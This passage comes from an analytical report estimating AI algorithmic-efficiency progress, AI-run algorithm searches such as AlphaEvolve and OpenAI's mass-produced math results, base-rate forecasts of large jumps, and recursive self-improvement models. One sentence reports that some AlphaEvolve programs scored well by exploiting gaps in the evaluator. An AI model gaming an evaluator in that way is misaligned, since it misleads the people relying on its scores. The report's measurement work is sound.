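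Data may also matter less for the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model benefits more from careful filtering because it has little capacity to spare. A large model can absorb lower-quality text, and strict filtering may leave too little to train it on. The choice of test also makes the gains from data look larger. Some modern datasets use filters that predict which text will improve a model's performance, while a general mixture of patents, computer code and scientific papers may do little for multiple-choice scores. The Pile, one such mixture, performed worse in these tests than the smaller 2019 dataset.

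These studies are compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' results, despite their titles. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the move to Transformers, the largest change in the reconstruction. Gundlach and colleagues held the dataset fixed and measured loss on it, so they could not have found a large effect from data. Taken together, the most plausible account is that the move to Transformers dominated progress from 2012 to 2023, while data contributed more than model recipes to public models after 2019, at least at small scale. This account offers little insight into the newest systems, because many of the gains since 2024 have come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers.

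Patel and Han also argue that efficiency is the wrong measure of what model research achieved. Much of that research made larger runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An efficiency test would score a change at zero if it does nothing for a small model, even though the same change could be essential for a model trained on thousands of processors.

### From 3-fold to 60-fold a year

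Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports published estimates of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over three years, the lower rate compounds to 27-fold and the higher to 216,000-fold. Much of the spread in estimates comes from researchers measuring different things.

The highest figure is from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025), which estimates how quickly later developers could match an existing capability with less compute. Scher took scores from an index of ten benchmarks and, for each level, identified the models that reached it with record-low compute and fitted a line through them. Across levels, the estimated reduction in compute had a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold.

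The rates behind these averages vary widely. One level gave a rate of about 2-fold a year, and another gave about 30,000-fold, based on six models released within seven months. A commenter suspected that the average was high because of Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute. Without them, the average was still 44-fold and the median did not change. It is harder to answer the objections that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, that test questions leak into the training data, and that later models can learn from the outputs of earlier ones. Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

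*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale. Epoch AI reports that the paper's main estimate is a 6-fold gain per year, while its direct comparisons between models give anywhere from 2-fold to 400-fold. There were too few suitable models to test whether the gains depend on scale. Direct comparisons can produce absurd rates when two models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, a rate that would compound to 244 million-fold over a year.

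| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6-fold | Benchmark scores of small models, 2019–2025, including better data |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Known changes extrapolated to large models, compared with an LSTM, 2012–2023 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5-fold | Accuracy of published image-recognition networks |
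| Ho and colleagues | about 3-fold | Loss of published language models, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | Combined benchmark scores of language models |
| Scher | 16- to 60-fold | Compute to catch up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 |

The table shows higher rates for catching up on benchmarks than for predicting text, as one would expect if distillation and targeted data help mainly with benchmarks. It does not show that progress has sped up, because the recent studies also use different measures.

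Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar halving times that were obtained in different ways: 8 months from Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from the falling prices of running open models.

Reasoning training probably accounts for some of the highest rates. It uses reinforcement learning to make a model work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times more training compute. If that happened within one year, it would turn that year's 3-fold gain into a 30-fold one. But reasoning models use much more compute for each answer, so part of the compute saved in training is used later,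 when the model answers users. Estimates based only on training compute don't count this later use.

Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, gives a personal best guess of about 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

### A correction for the choices that labs make

Another problem with the statistical estimates is that nobody assigned compute and data to the models at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho and colleagues treat all models from the same year as equally well designed. But some labs have better algorithms than others, and this may affect how much data they use.

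If labs with better algorithms need less data to compete, models trained on small datasets will look surprisingly good. The fitted equation then underestimates how much extra data helps and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. The bias reverses if labs with better algorithms use more data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 93% when better algorithms went with smaller datasets, and as 16.5% when they went with larger ones. Whitfill warns against taking the exact size of these biases too seriously, because it depends on how much the simulated labs differ.

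In experiments with fixed algorithms, the exponent for data is about 0.37, but in Ho and colleagues' fit it is about 0.04. Whitfill takes this gap as evidence that the fit overestimates progress. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by the data exponent, so the estimated rate could be about nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would reduce it from 3-fold a year to about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

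A correction that large is hard to reconcile with Patel and Han's experiments. They found a gain of 57% a year at small scale, and this bias cannot affect their result because they chose the recipes, data and compute themselves. However, they measured benchmark scores instead of loss, so the comparison is rough.

### How claimed improvements fare on retesting

Most of the individual improvements that researchers have retested are real but small. In the removal tests, Gundlach and colleagues found several gains between 1.1-fold and 1.9-fold and two changes that made almost no difference. Independent tests show that rotary position encoding helps, but estimates of the gain vary. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 44% and cite other estimates of 10–30% and 70%.

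The measured gain from a new optimizer depends heavily on the older one's settings. In 2025 Teodora Srećković and colleagues found that SGD, long believed to be inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, performs almost as well with the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues used the settings that Srećković's team recommended and still measured a 1.67-fold advantage for AdamW, but they could hardly train a Transformer with SGD at all in batches of more than 128 examples. Part of an optimizer's apparent advantage may therefore be that it is easier to tune, which still helps people who cannot afford many trial runs.

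Architecture changes have a similar record. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison by Klaus Greff and others in which many variants of the LSTM helped little. Patel and Han found that a later recipe called NeoX beat GPT-2 at smaller budgets but did worse at the largest one. Noise may explain the reversal, since NeoX did better when they measured loss on a fixed dataset.

Small tests can also miss failures at large scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. A researcher who tested the Transformer only on tiny models would have made the opposite error and badly underestimated it.

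*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most efficiency gains to many incremental changes that add up. The removal tests are evidence against this for the components they cover, since four modern components together gave only a 1.33-fold gain. The tests do not rule it out for data, reinforcement learning or the engineering of large training runs, where hundreds of small improvements may matter and few outsiders can test them.

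The reconstruction allows a crude count of how often an improvement is large. It covers about eight types of change: the Transformer, the rebalancing of size and data, mixture-of-experts models, normalization, optimizers, position encodings, activation functions and learning-rate schedules. Only the Transformer brought more than a tenfold gain at 2023 scale. That is 12.5% of the changes, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 47%. Developers widely adopted these changes, and the share must be much lower among all the improvements researchers have proposed, many of which nobody uses.

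## Trials in which AI systems look for better algorithms

A count of adopted improvements leaves out the ideas that failed. Since 2025, AI companies have run trials in which one system works through dozens or thousands of problems, so we know the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. The historical rates come almost entirely from human researchers, and these trials give the first figures for searches by AI systems.

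Headlines about these trials rarely distinguish between kinds of success. A success can mean faster code for a known method with the same time complexity, a lower constant or exponent, or a change of complexity class, such as the move from exponential to polynomial time that produced most of the survey's transformative gains.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and gives it a score. The system then repeats a loop:

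1. It passes some of the better-scoring programs to a language model, along with any advice from the user.
2. The model writes modified versions of them.
3. The evaluator runs each version and scores it.
4. The versions with higher scores become the starting points for the next round.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the problem of finding a 50-node network with as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. An ordinary search would add or remove one link at a time. AlphaEvolve instead changes a program, which for most problems is itself a search method. Here, the program might have 100 seconds to improve on the best network so far. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a search that checks millions of networks with little computation.

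The table shows how AlphaEvolve did on two lists of mathematical problems. The first row comes from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and the second from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

| Trial | Problems | Improved the best known result | Matched it | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 50 | 20% | About 75% | About 5% |
| November 2025 | 67 | 23 (34%) | 36 (54%) | 8 (12%) |

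The second list grew out of the first, so the two are not independent samples. The second list also includes solved problems, on which AlphaEvolve could at best match the known answer, so its success rate on problems with room for improvement was above 34%.

Most of the improvements were small. AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size. The previous record was 592. On a problem about sets of points that contain a line in every direction, it improved only the smallest terms of the formula. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have found any of the results in a few months. His team needed a day or two for each, often in fields they did not know well.

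Few of the 67 problems involve finding a faster algorithm, though. AlphaEvolve wrote search programs to find sphere arrangements and similar objects, and nobody needs the programs afterwards. Its clearest algorithmic result is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Larger matrices can be split repeatedly into 4 by 4 grids of blocks, so the saving compounds. The exponent that describes how the number of multiplications grows with matrix size falls from log₄ 49 ≈ 2.807 to log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792, which saves about 10% of the multiplications for 1,024 by 1,024 matrices. Other methods had already brought the exponent down to about 2.37, so the record did not change.

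### How much the people contributed

Mathematicians and AlphaEvolve achieved these success rates together. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. In one experiment, it kept producing sets of points larger than the best known ones. The researchers then told it that a smaller size was possible, without saying how to reach it, and it found sets of that size. Researchers can give such a hint only when somebody already knows the answer, so the share of known results that AlphaEvolve matched is weak evidence of how likely it is to make a discovery.

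The evaluator matters just as much, because some programs scored well by exploiting gaps in it. Georgiev and colleagues say preparation usually took a few hours per problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The loop is easier to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

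### Faster code for known methods

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own software. AlphaEvolve sped up one part of the code that trains the Gemini models by 23%, which shortened training by 1%, so that part must have taken only about 5% of the training time. A 1% reduction saves a substantial amount of money at Google's scale, but it is tiny next to the roughly 3-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models. AlphaEvolve also found a program that speeds up a standard component of Transformers by up to 32.5% and a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

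Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports larger gains at other companies. Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its models, and Schrödinger made its simulations of molecular forces about four times faster. A logistics firm improved its delivery routes by 10.4%, on a version of the travelling salesman problem. These gains would all score zero in the worst-case survey. They were also selected from the system's biggest successes, with no count of the projects that produced no improvement.

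Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up. This is strong evidence that models are getting better at optimising code, but results on one task don't show how often they would succeed on others.

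### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

OpenAI ran by far the largest trial, in which an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 open problems. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by the model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, these form 372 families of related results, each with a main result and sometimes consequences or alternative proofs. Counting each family as one solved problem, the success rate was about 9%.

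*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. The full solutions would be about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted. Computer-checked proofs completely cover 42% of the families. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

The 9% could also be too low. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the 722 manuscripts are the ones OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. The model may therefore have solved lesser problems that nobody counted. The rate also depends on the list. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%.

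The model usually got one prompt per problem, and thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes an instruction to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. There were about 11 attempts per success, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000.

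### Faster algorithms among the results

Most of these results have nothing to do with faster algorithms. The best-known one narrows down where the Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of prime numbers, can equal zero. It lets some algorithms work without random choices, but the random versions were already fast. Another result proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions.

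Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists 40 families in theoretical computer science. Going by their titles, eight or nine give a faster running time, which is about 2% of the 372. A few others, such as those on approximate counting, may also contain new fast algorithms. The success rate on algorithm problems depends on how many of the 4,000 problems were of that kind. If there were 100, eight or nine successes would match the overall rate of 9%. If there were 400, the rate would be only 2%.

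The next table gives six improvements to algorithms for well-known problems. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists five of them as of 12 October 2026, along with each problem's bound before AI agents improved it. Two of the five, for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths, were found outside OpenAI's release. The sixth, for subset sum, comes from Fortnow's list.

| Problem | Steps before | Steps after | Saving, ignoring constants |
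|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two N by N matrices | N^2.371 | N^2.25 | 2.3-fold at N = 1,000 |
| 3SUM: do any three of n numbers add up to zero? | n² | n^1.962 | 1.7-fold at n = 1 million |
| Subset sum: do some of n numbers add up to a given total? | 2^(0.5n) | 2^(0.49n) | 2-fold at n = 100 |
| All-pairs shortest paths, V junctions | V³ | V^2.99942 | 0.8% at V = 1 million |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | n log n | n × (log n)^0.9985 | 0.5% at n = 1 million |
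| Fourier transform (splitting a signal into frequencies) | n log n | n × (log n)^0.999 | 0.3% at n = 1 million |

AI has found asymptotically faster algorithms for several standard textbook problems, but the gains at realistic sizes are very small, and constant factors probably cancel them for now. thezvi reports that neither the matrix method nor the method for multiplying whole numbers is faster in practice so far. A larger gain may come from OpenAI's almost-linear method for matching, the problem of pairing up as many linked nodes of a network as possible. For a general network of n nodes, earlier exact methods took about √n times as many steps, or 1,000 times as many for a million nodes.

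The small gains still surprised experts, who had long expected n log n to be the limit for multiplying numbers. OpenAI's first version lowered the exponent of log n by 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵, so the saving for any number a computer can store would appear only around the 55th decimal place. Within a week others had raised the reduction to about 0.0015, which still saves only half a per cent on such numbers.

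The jump in matrix multiplication was sudden by AI Impacts' measure. The exponent fell by about 0.005 between 1990 and 2026, and then by 0.121 at once. That drop equals roughly 900 years of progress at the 1990–2026 rate, but only 16 years at the average rate since 1969, when Strassen's method gave an exponent of 2.81. Both figures pass the ten-year threshold.

AI has also produced proofs about the limits of algorithms. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, describes a November proof by OpenAI that no exact method for matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 2.25. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun has announced an exponent of 2, and the two results cannot both be right. OpenAI's model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, an assumption behind the guarantee for Yau and colleagues' neural networks.

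Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* reports that in late October OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a faster algorithm. Ryan Williams, the MIT professor whom OpenAI chose to check the work, discusses the strong version, SETH, so the algorithm probably refutes that one. Refuting either version refutes SETH, because SETH implies the weaker hypothesis. The proof that edit distance needs quadratic time assumed SETH, so that family of algorithms may still have room for improvement.

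### Changes of complexity class

Only two or three of OpenAI's results change a problem's complexity class. The clearest is a polynomial-time method for scheduling jobs on three identical machines. The jobs are presumably of equal length, with some having to wait for others to finish, because the problem is NP-hard when lengths are arbitrary. Michael Garey and David Johnson listed the equal-length version as an open problem in their 1979 textbook on NP-completeness.

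The second result is an OpenAI method for working out who wins games in which two players move a token around a network. It takes quasipolynomial time, roughly n^(log n) steps, which lies between polynomial and exponential. A method that fast had existed since 2017 for parity games, one of the three types in the title.

A possible third is a method for factoring polynomials without random choices. If it runs in polynomial time, it changes the complexity class only for methods that don't use randomness, since fast random methods have existed for decades.

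| Outcome | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Faster code or a better rule of thumb for a known method | About a dozen | Gemini training code, delivery routes, Anthropic's test |
| Better constant, logarithmic factor or exponent | About ten | 4 by 4 matrices, the six problems in the table above, matching, satisfiability |
| Change of complexity class | Two or three | Three-machine scheduling, games on networks |

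Excluding the faster code, two or three of the AI systems' dozen or so improvements changed a problem's class. In the textbook survey, roughly 15 of 163 improvements (9%) were transformative. The AI share looks higher, but the 95% interval for two cases in twelve is about 5% to 45%, which includes the survey's 9%. OpenAI also published only the results it considered significant, which favours large improvements.

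### From attempts to yearly rates

These success rates don't apply to algorithm families in general, because the organisers chose problems that suited the systems. AlphaEvolve needs a score that a program can compute and that rises gradually as solutions improve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a benchmark of open problems, accepts only problems whose solutions a program can check. A program can time an algorithm on test inputs, but those timings can't show that the algorithm's worst-case running time grows like n^1.9. Multiplying 4 by 4 matrices was an exception, because anyone can verify by algebra that a method with 48 multiplications works and then calculate the exponent. Models that write proofs can handle many more algorithm problems, which is probably one reason the October results contain so many lower exponents and AlphaEvolve's contain so few.

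Reporting also varies. Georgiev and colleagues aimed to report results for every problem they tried, even those they attempted only briefly. Google's lists of deployed gains contain only successes. OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted but, according to Leech and colleagues, published the prompts for only ten of the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who wants others to be able to rerun the model before anyone relies on the figure of one prompt per problem. Even if every proof is correct, hidden retries would lower the success rate per attempt.

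OpenAI's 9% is the chance of success per attempt of a few hours, while the 0.7% of textbook families that improved each year in the 2010s is a chance per year, in which any number of researchers may have tried. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, especially since a company can make thousands of attempts in a month. If each new attempt had an independent 9% chance, ten more rounds would solve over 60% of the remaining problems. The same model would almost certainly solve far fewer, because the first round already solved the problems that suited it best. A stronger model could do better, but the trial gives no way to separate these two effects.

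The October results also drew on a backlog of problems. Mathematicians had spent decades stating them precisely and developing partial methods, and the model went through them all at once. About eight of the survey's 113 families improved in all of the 2010s, whereas AI improved results on at least six well-known algorithm problems within about a week. This shows how fast a new search method can use up the problems within its reach, but that pace can't be assumed to continue once those problems are gone.

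### How much of the search AI now does

Yearly rates also depend on how much searching is done, and at AI companies that amount is changing quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

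If people led as much work as before and the 26% that Claude led was all additional, the total would have grown by about 35% (1 ÷ 0.74). This fits Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which reports that in August Anthropic considered its AI research significantly faster with AI help, but not yet twice as fast. The true increase could be smaller if Claude mostly took over work that people would have done anyway, or larger if it also sped up the 74% that people led.

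There is weaker evidence that AI systems can lead research, which requires choosing what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a test in which Claude's choice of next step was better than a researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But BeInCrypto reports that the test used sessions in which the researcher was about to make a bad choice. Bad choices are easier to improve on than typical ones, so Claude would choose better less than 64% of the time in typical sessions. The rise from 51% is more informative, provided the sessions were equally hard in both months.

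## Using these rates to forecast AI algorithms

AI systems have led a noticeable share of AI research for less than a year, which is too short to show how often such work produces a large advance. A forecaster therefore has to start from what human researchers achieved and adjust it. Transformative improvement occurred in 14% of algorithm families, but that figure covers records of up to 80 years, so it can't be used as AI's chance of a breakthrough in a given period. At the crude textbook rate of about 0.3% a year, a family takes about 50 years to reach a 14% chance. Many of the families that saw transformative improvement also went from exponential to polynomial time, a change with no clear equivalent in AI training.

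### Defining the event

People with different expectations should be able to agree afterwards on whether a forecasted event happened. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked whether the growth rate of "conceptual AI insights" would remain linear in 2019, but people could disagree about what counts as an insight. It also asked how few frames of play a program would need by 2020 to match the Atari scores of a basic DQN, an early game-playing network, which anyone can answer from the test results.

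A forecaster could estimate the probability that, by the end of 2031, a new AI training method will match the performance of the best earlier method with at most a tenth of the compute, at the largest scale at which anyone has tested both. The forecaster would still have to decide whether better data counts, and whether several changes released together count as one method.

The survey's threshold for a transformative improvement, a gain of more than 1,000% a year, is too strict to use here. From 2012 to 2023, that rate would compound to a gain of at least 285 billion-fold. The move to the Transformer brought an estimated 352-fold gain at 2023 scale, or 70% a year over the same period.

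### Two reference classes

The next step is to find a set of past cases and divide the number of events by the years of record. This gives a yearly rate, which converts to a chance for the forecast period:

chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−rate × years).

The table does this for two classes. For AI training, it counts the Transformer as the only large step.

| | Textbook families | AI training, 2012–2023 |
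|---|---|---|
| Large steps | about 15 | 1 |
| Years of record | about 5,500 family-years | 11 |
| Yearly rate | about 0.3% | about 9% |
| Chance within 5 years | about 1.4% | about 37% |
| Chance within 10 years | about 3% | about 60% |

The AI column is based on a single event, so its estimates are very uncertain. If the yearly rate were 0.23%, the chance of seeing at least one event in 11 years would be about 2.5%, and if it were 51%, the chance of seeing at most one would be about the same. Those limits give a chance of anywhere from 1% to 92% of at least one event in five years. The textbook rate is just inside the range of yearly rates, so one event cannot rule it out.

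Even this range favors the AI figure too much, because the class became an obvious choice only after the event. Suppose 100 fields each have a 0.3% yearly chance of a large step. Over 11 years, about three of them will have one. Someone who looks only at those three and divides one event by 11 years will get 9% a year for each, 30 times the true rate. If nobody would have considered a class without an event, a count of one can exclude very high rates but puts no lower limit on the rate. This is because, given that at least one event occurred, exactly one is most likely when the rate is close to zero.

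The classes also differ in how large an improvement must be to count. If all 163 improvements in the textbook survey counted as large, the textbook rate would be about 3% a year, a third of the AI rate. The stricter definition used for the textbook rate therefore explains much of the gap, but not all of it.

Counting only one large step is a judgment call. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the gain from early reasoning models at about tenfold on three benchmarks, which could make them a second large step. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says they were as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Two events from 2012 to 2026 would give a rate of 14% a year, or about a 51% chance of at least one in five years. Requiring a 1,000-fold gain would reduce the count to zero.

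### Combining and widening the estimates

Because the forecast is about AI, it should give some weight to AI's own record. One way to combine that record with the textbook evidence is to treat the textbook evidence as extra years of watching AI, during which large steps arrived at a rate of 0.3% a year. With 100 such years, the forecaster adds 0.3 events to the one observed and 100 years to the 11 observed, which gives 1.3 ÷ 111, or about 1.2% a year.

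| Weight on the textbook record | Combined yearly rate | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 37% |
| 30 years | 2.7% | 12% |
| 100 years | 1.2% | 6% |
| 1,000 years | 0.4% | 2% |

Even a modest weight on the textbook record lowers the forecast to far below 37%, but the uncertainty is still large. With a weight of 100 years, the standard method for this kind of pooling (a gamma distribution) gives a 95% range of about 0.3% to 18% for the five-year chance. The forecaster can still use 6% as an estimate, but should expect new evidence to change it a lot. The selection problem also remains, and it is a reason to prefer the heavier weights.

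The last step is to adjust the forecast for what is different now. More research effort should help, but the historical rates already reflect rapidly growing effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses estimates that staff and experimental compute at leading labs both roughly tripled each year, while the efficiency of algorithms also tripled. If steady progress required that much growth in effort, continued growth at the same pace is no reason to raise the forecast.

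Research effort beyond the old trend is a better reason to raise the estimate. If AI systems have added about a third to total research, and the chance of a large step rises in proportion, the 6% becomes roughly 8%. That may be too high, since AI systems could be better at small improvements than at large ones. In a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found savings cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns from paying human researchers declined only at a much higher level of spending.

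### Whether the textbook record transfers to AI

How much weight the textbook record deserves depends on how similar its problems are to AI training. In its favour, it covers 110 families over many decades, including many that stagnated, and nobody assembled it to make a point about AI. The best objection is that people working on a textbook problem try to solve a fixed problem in fewer steps, while some of the biggest advances in AI came from new ways of framing the task. Adding more textbook problems to the record wouldn't help us estimate how often reframing a task leads to large advances.

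The record of other technologies also points to a low starting rate. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts starts from a base rate of large jumps that it calls extremely low, then considers whether anything about AGI justifies a higher one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. AI Impacts finds none of the arguments for a higher rate convincing but considers the question open. It wrote this before finishing its search for jumps, when it had verified only about five. The later count of 20 robust jumps makes "extremely low" harder to justify, but the average rate of the largest jumps is still low, at 0.1% per trend per year.

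The strongest objection to using textbook rates is that AI has no known optimum, whereas up to 64% of the textbook families had reached theirs. But algorithms can be close to a limit that nobody has identified yet, as was probably the case for edit distance. Some parts of AI training also have obvious limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of low-level code that is 50% efficient, which can at most double in speed.

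The 14% may also be a poor guide to AI because it comes entirely from exact methods, while AI models give approximate answers. But approximation algorithms for the same textbook problems followed a similar pattern, with almost no gain for most problems and enormous gains for a few. This suggests that AI algorithms may follow that pattern too, even if the percentages differ.

Large-scale deep learning is also young and very well funded. Textbook families seem to have made many of their leaps soon after their first algorithm, so an average over their whole history could be too low for a young field. The effect of funding is harder to interpret, because funding can also make progress smoother. AI Impacts illustrates this with an imaginary gun that becomes 100 times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly 100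 times more to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but value for money would not, because the better gun would cost far more. Similarly, if everyone can see that an advance in AI would be very valuable, companies will probably pay for worse versions of it first.

Finally, AI training is a collection of problems rather than one family. It includes preparing data, choosing an architecture, adjusting parameters and keeping thousands of processors busy. More parts mean more chances for a leap, but each leap matters less. Suppose ten independent parts each use a tenth of the compute and have a 0.3% yearly chance of a leap. The chance of at least one leap is about 3% a year, but nearly eliminating one part's compute saves only about 10% of the total. However, some changes, such as the Transformer, affect nearly every part at once, so the forecaster should count large gains in the whole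 system, not in its components.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a simple, powerful method is still waiting to be found. If intelligence depends on one such method, its discovery could bring a sudden jump. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and jumps were still rare. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a given approach allows, a view it loosely associates with Paul Christiano. Christiano expects gradual progress, but the post's author expects a future switch to a different approach, which researchers would then make efficient very quickly. The textbook record cannot settle this because it shows how often old problems got better algorithms and does not track how often a field replaced its whole approach.

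### What the 2026 models assume

AI Impacts said it would take the idea of runaway AI progress more seriously if quantitative models of the feedback between AI and AI research pointed to very fast growth. Researchers published several models of this feedback in 2026, and the results depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress.

The simplest approach is to assume that algorithms improve by the same factor every year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption to compare a leading developer, whose training spending grows exponentially, with a smaller one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The smaller developer eventually catches up on any measure with a maximum, such as a test marked out of 100, because both approach the maximum. The leader can stay ahead forever if the measure has no maximum, such as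 the length of task a model can complete.

Fogelson and colleagues assume that both developers gain equally from better algorithms. But Gundlach and colleagues, who include several of the same people, found that the largest gains grow with compute, so the smaller developer would benefit less. Cheaper hardware alone would still let it catch up on measures with a maximum, but this could take much longer. If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, a fixed budget buys the equivalent of ten times as much compute after 1.7 years, compared with 8.8 years from better hardware alone.

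*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in compute or human labour. In its main calculation, this happens if the product of three quantities is above 1:

1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both triple each year, so the return is 1.
2. The proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.
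3. The number of points gained per unit of growth in efficiency. This is 6.5 when growth is measured in natural logarithms, or about 4.5 points per doubling.

Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if each index point adds at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since early 2025. That is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold, and according to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

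But the conclusion depends on efficiency tripling each year. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates, leaving everything else the same.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Increase needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives 10-fold a year as a best guess for all training. At that rate, the estimated 9% would exceed the threshold. It would no longer do so if the rate were below about 7-fold a year, which is well within the range of published estimates.

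Under the paper's alternative formula, in which better algorithms need enough compute to be useful, even a sudden leap in algorithms would bring limited progress until developers had built more computers. The paper also gives a good counterargument, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size, and might find them.

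Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also asks whether progress could keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed number of researchers. In this model, it can only if AI takes over research tasks fast enough and the amount of research it can do per unit of compute also grows fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if AI only takes over more tasks, the same compute has to cover all of them.

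The evidence on efficiency is weaker. Tadepalli pools four estimates and divides the result by the growth of research staff to get a return, which satisfies the condition if it is above 1. The table shows what each estimate would imply on its own.

| Estimate | Gain a year | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Language-model training (Ho and colleagues) | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
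| Image recognition (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.09-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Pooled | 2.5-fold | | 1.07 |

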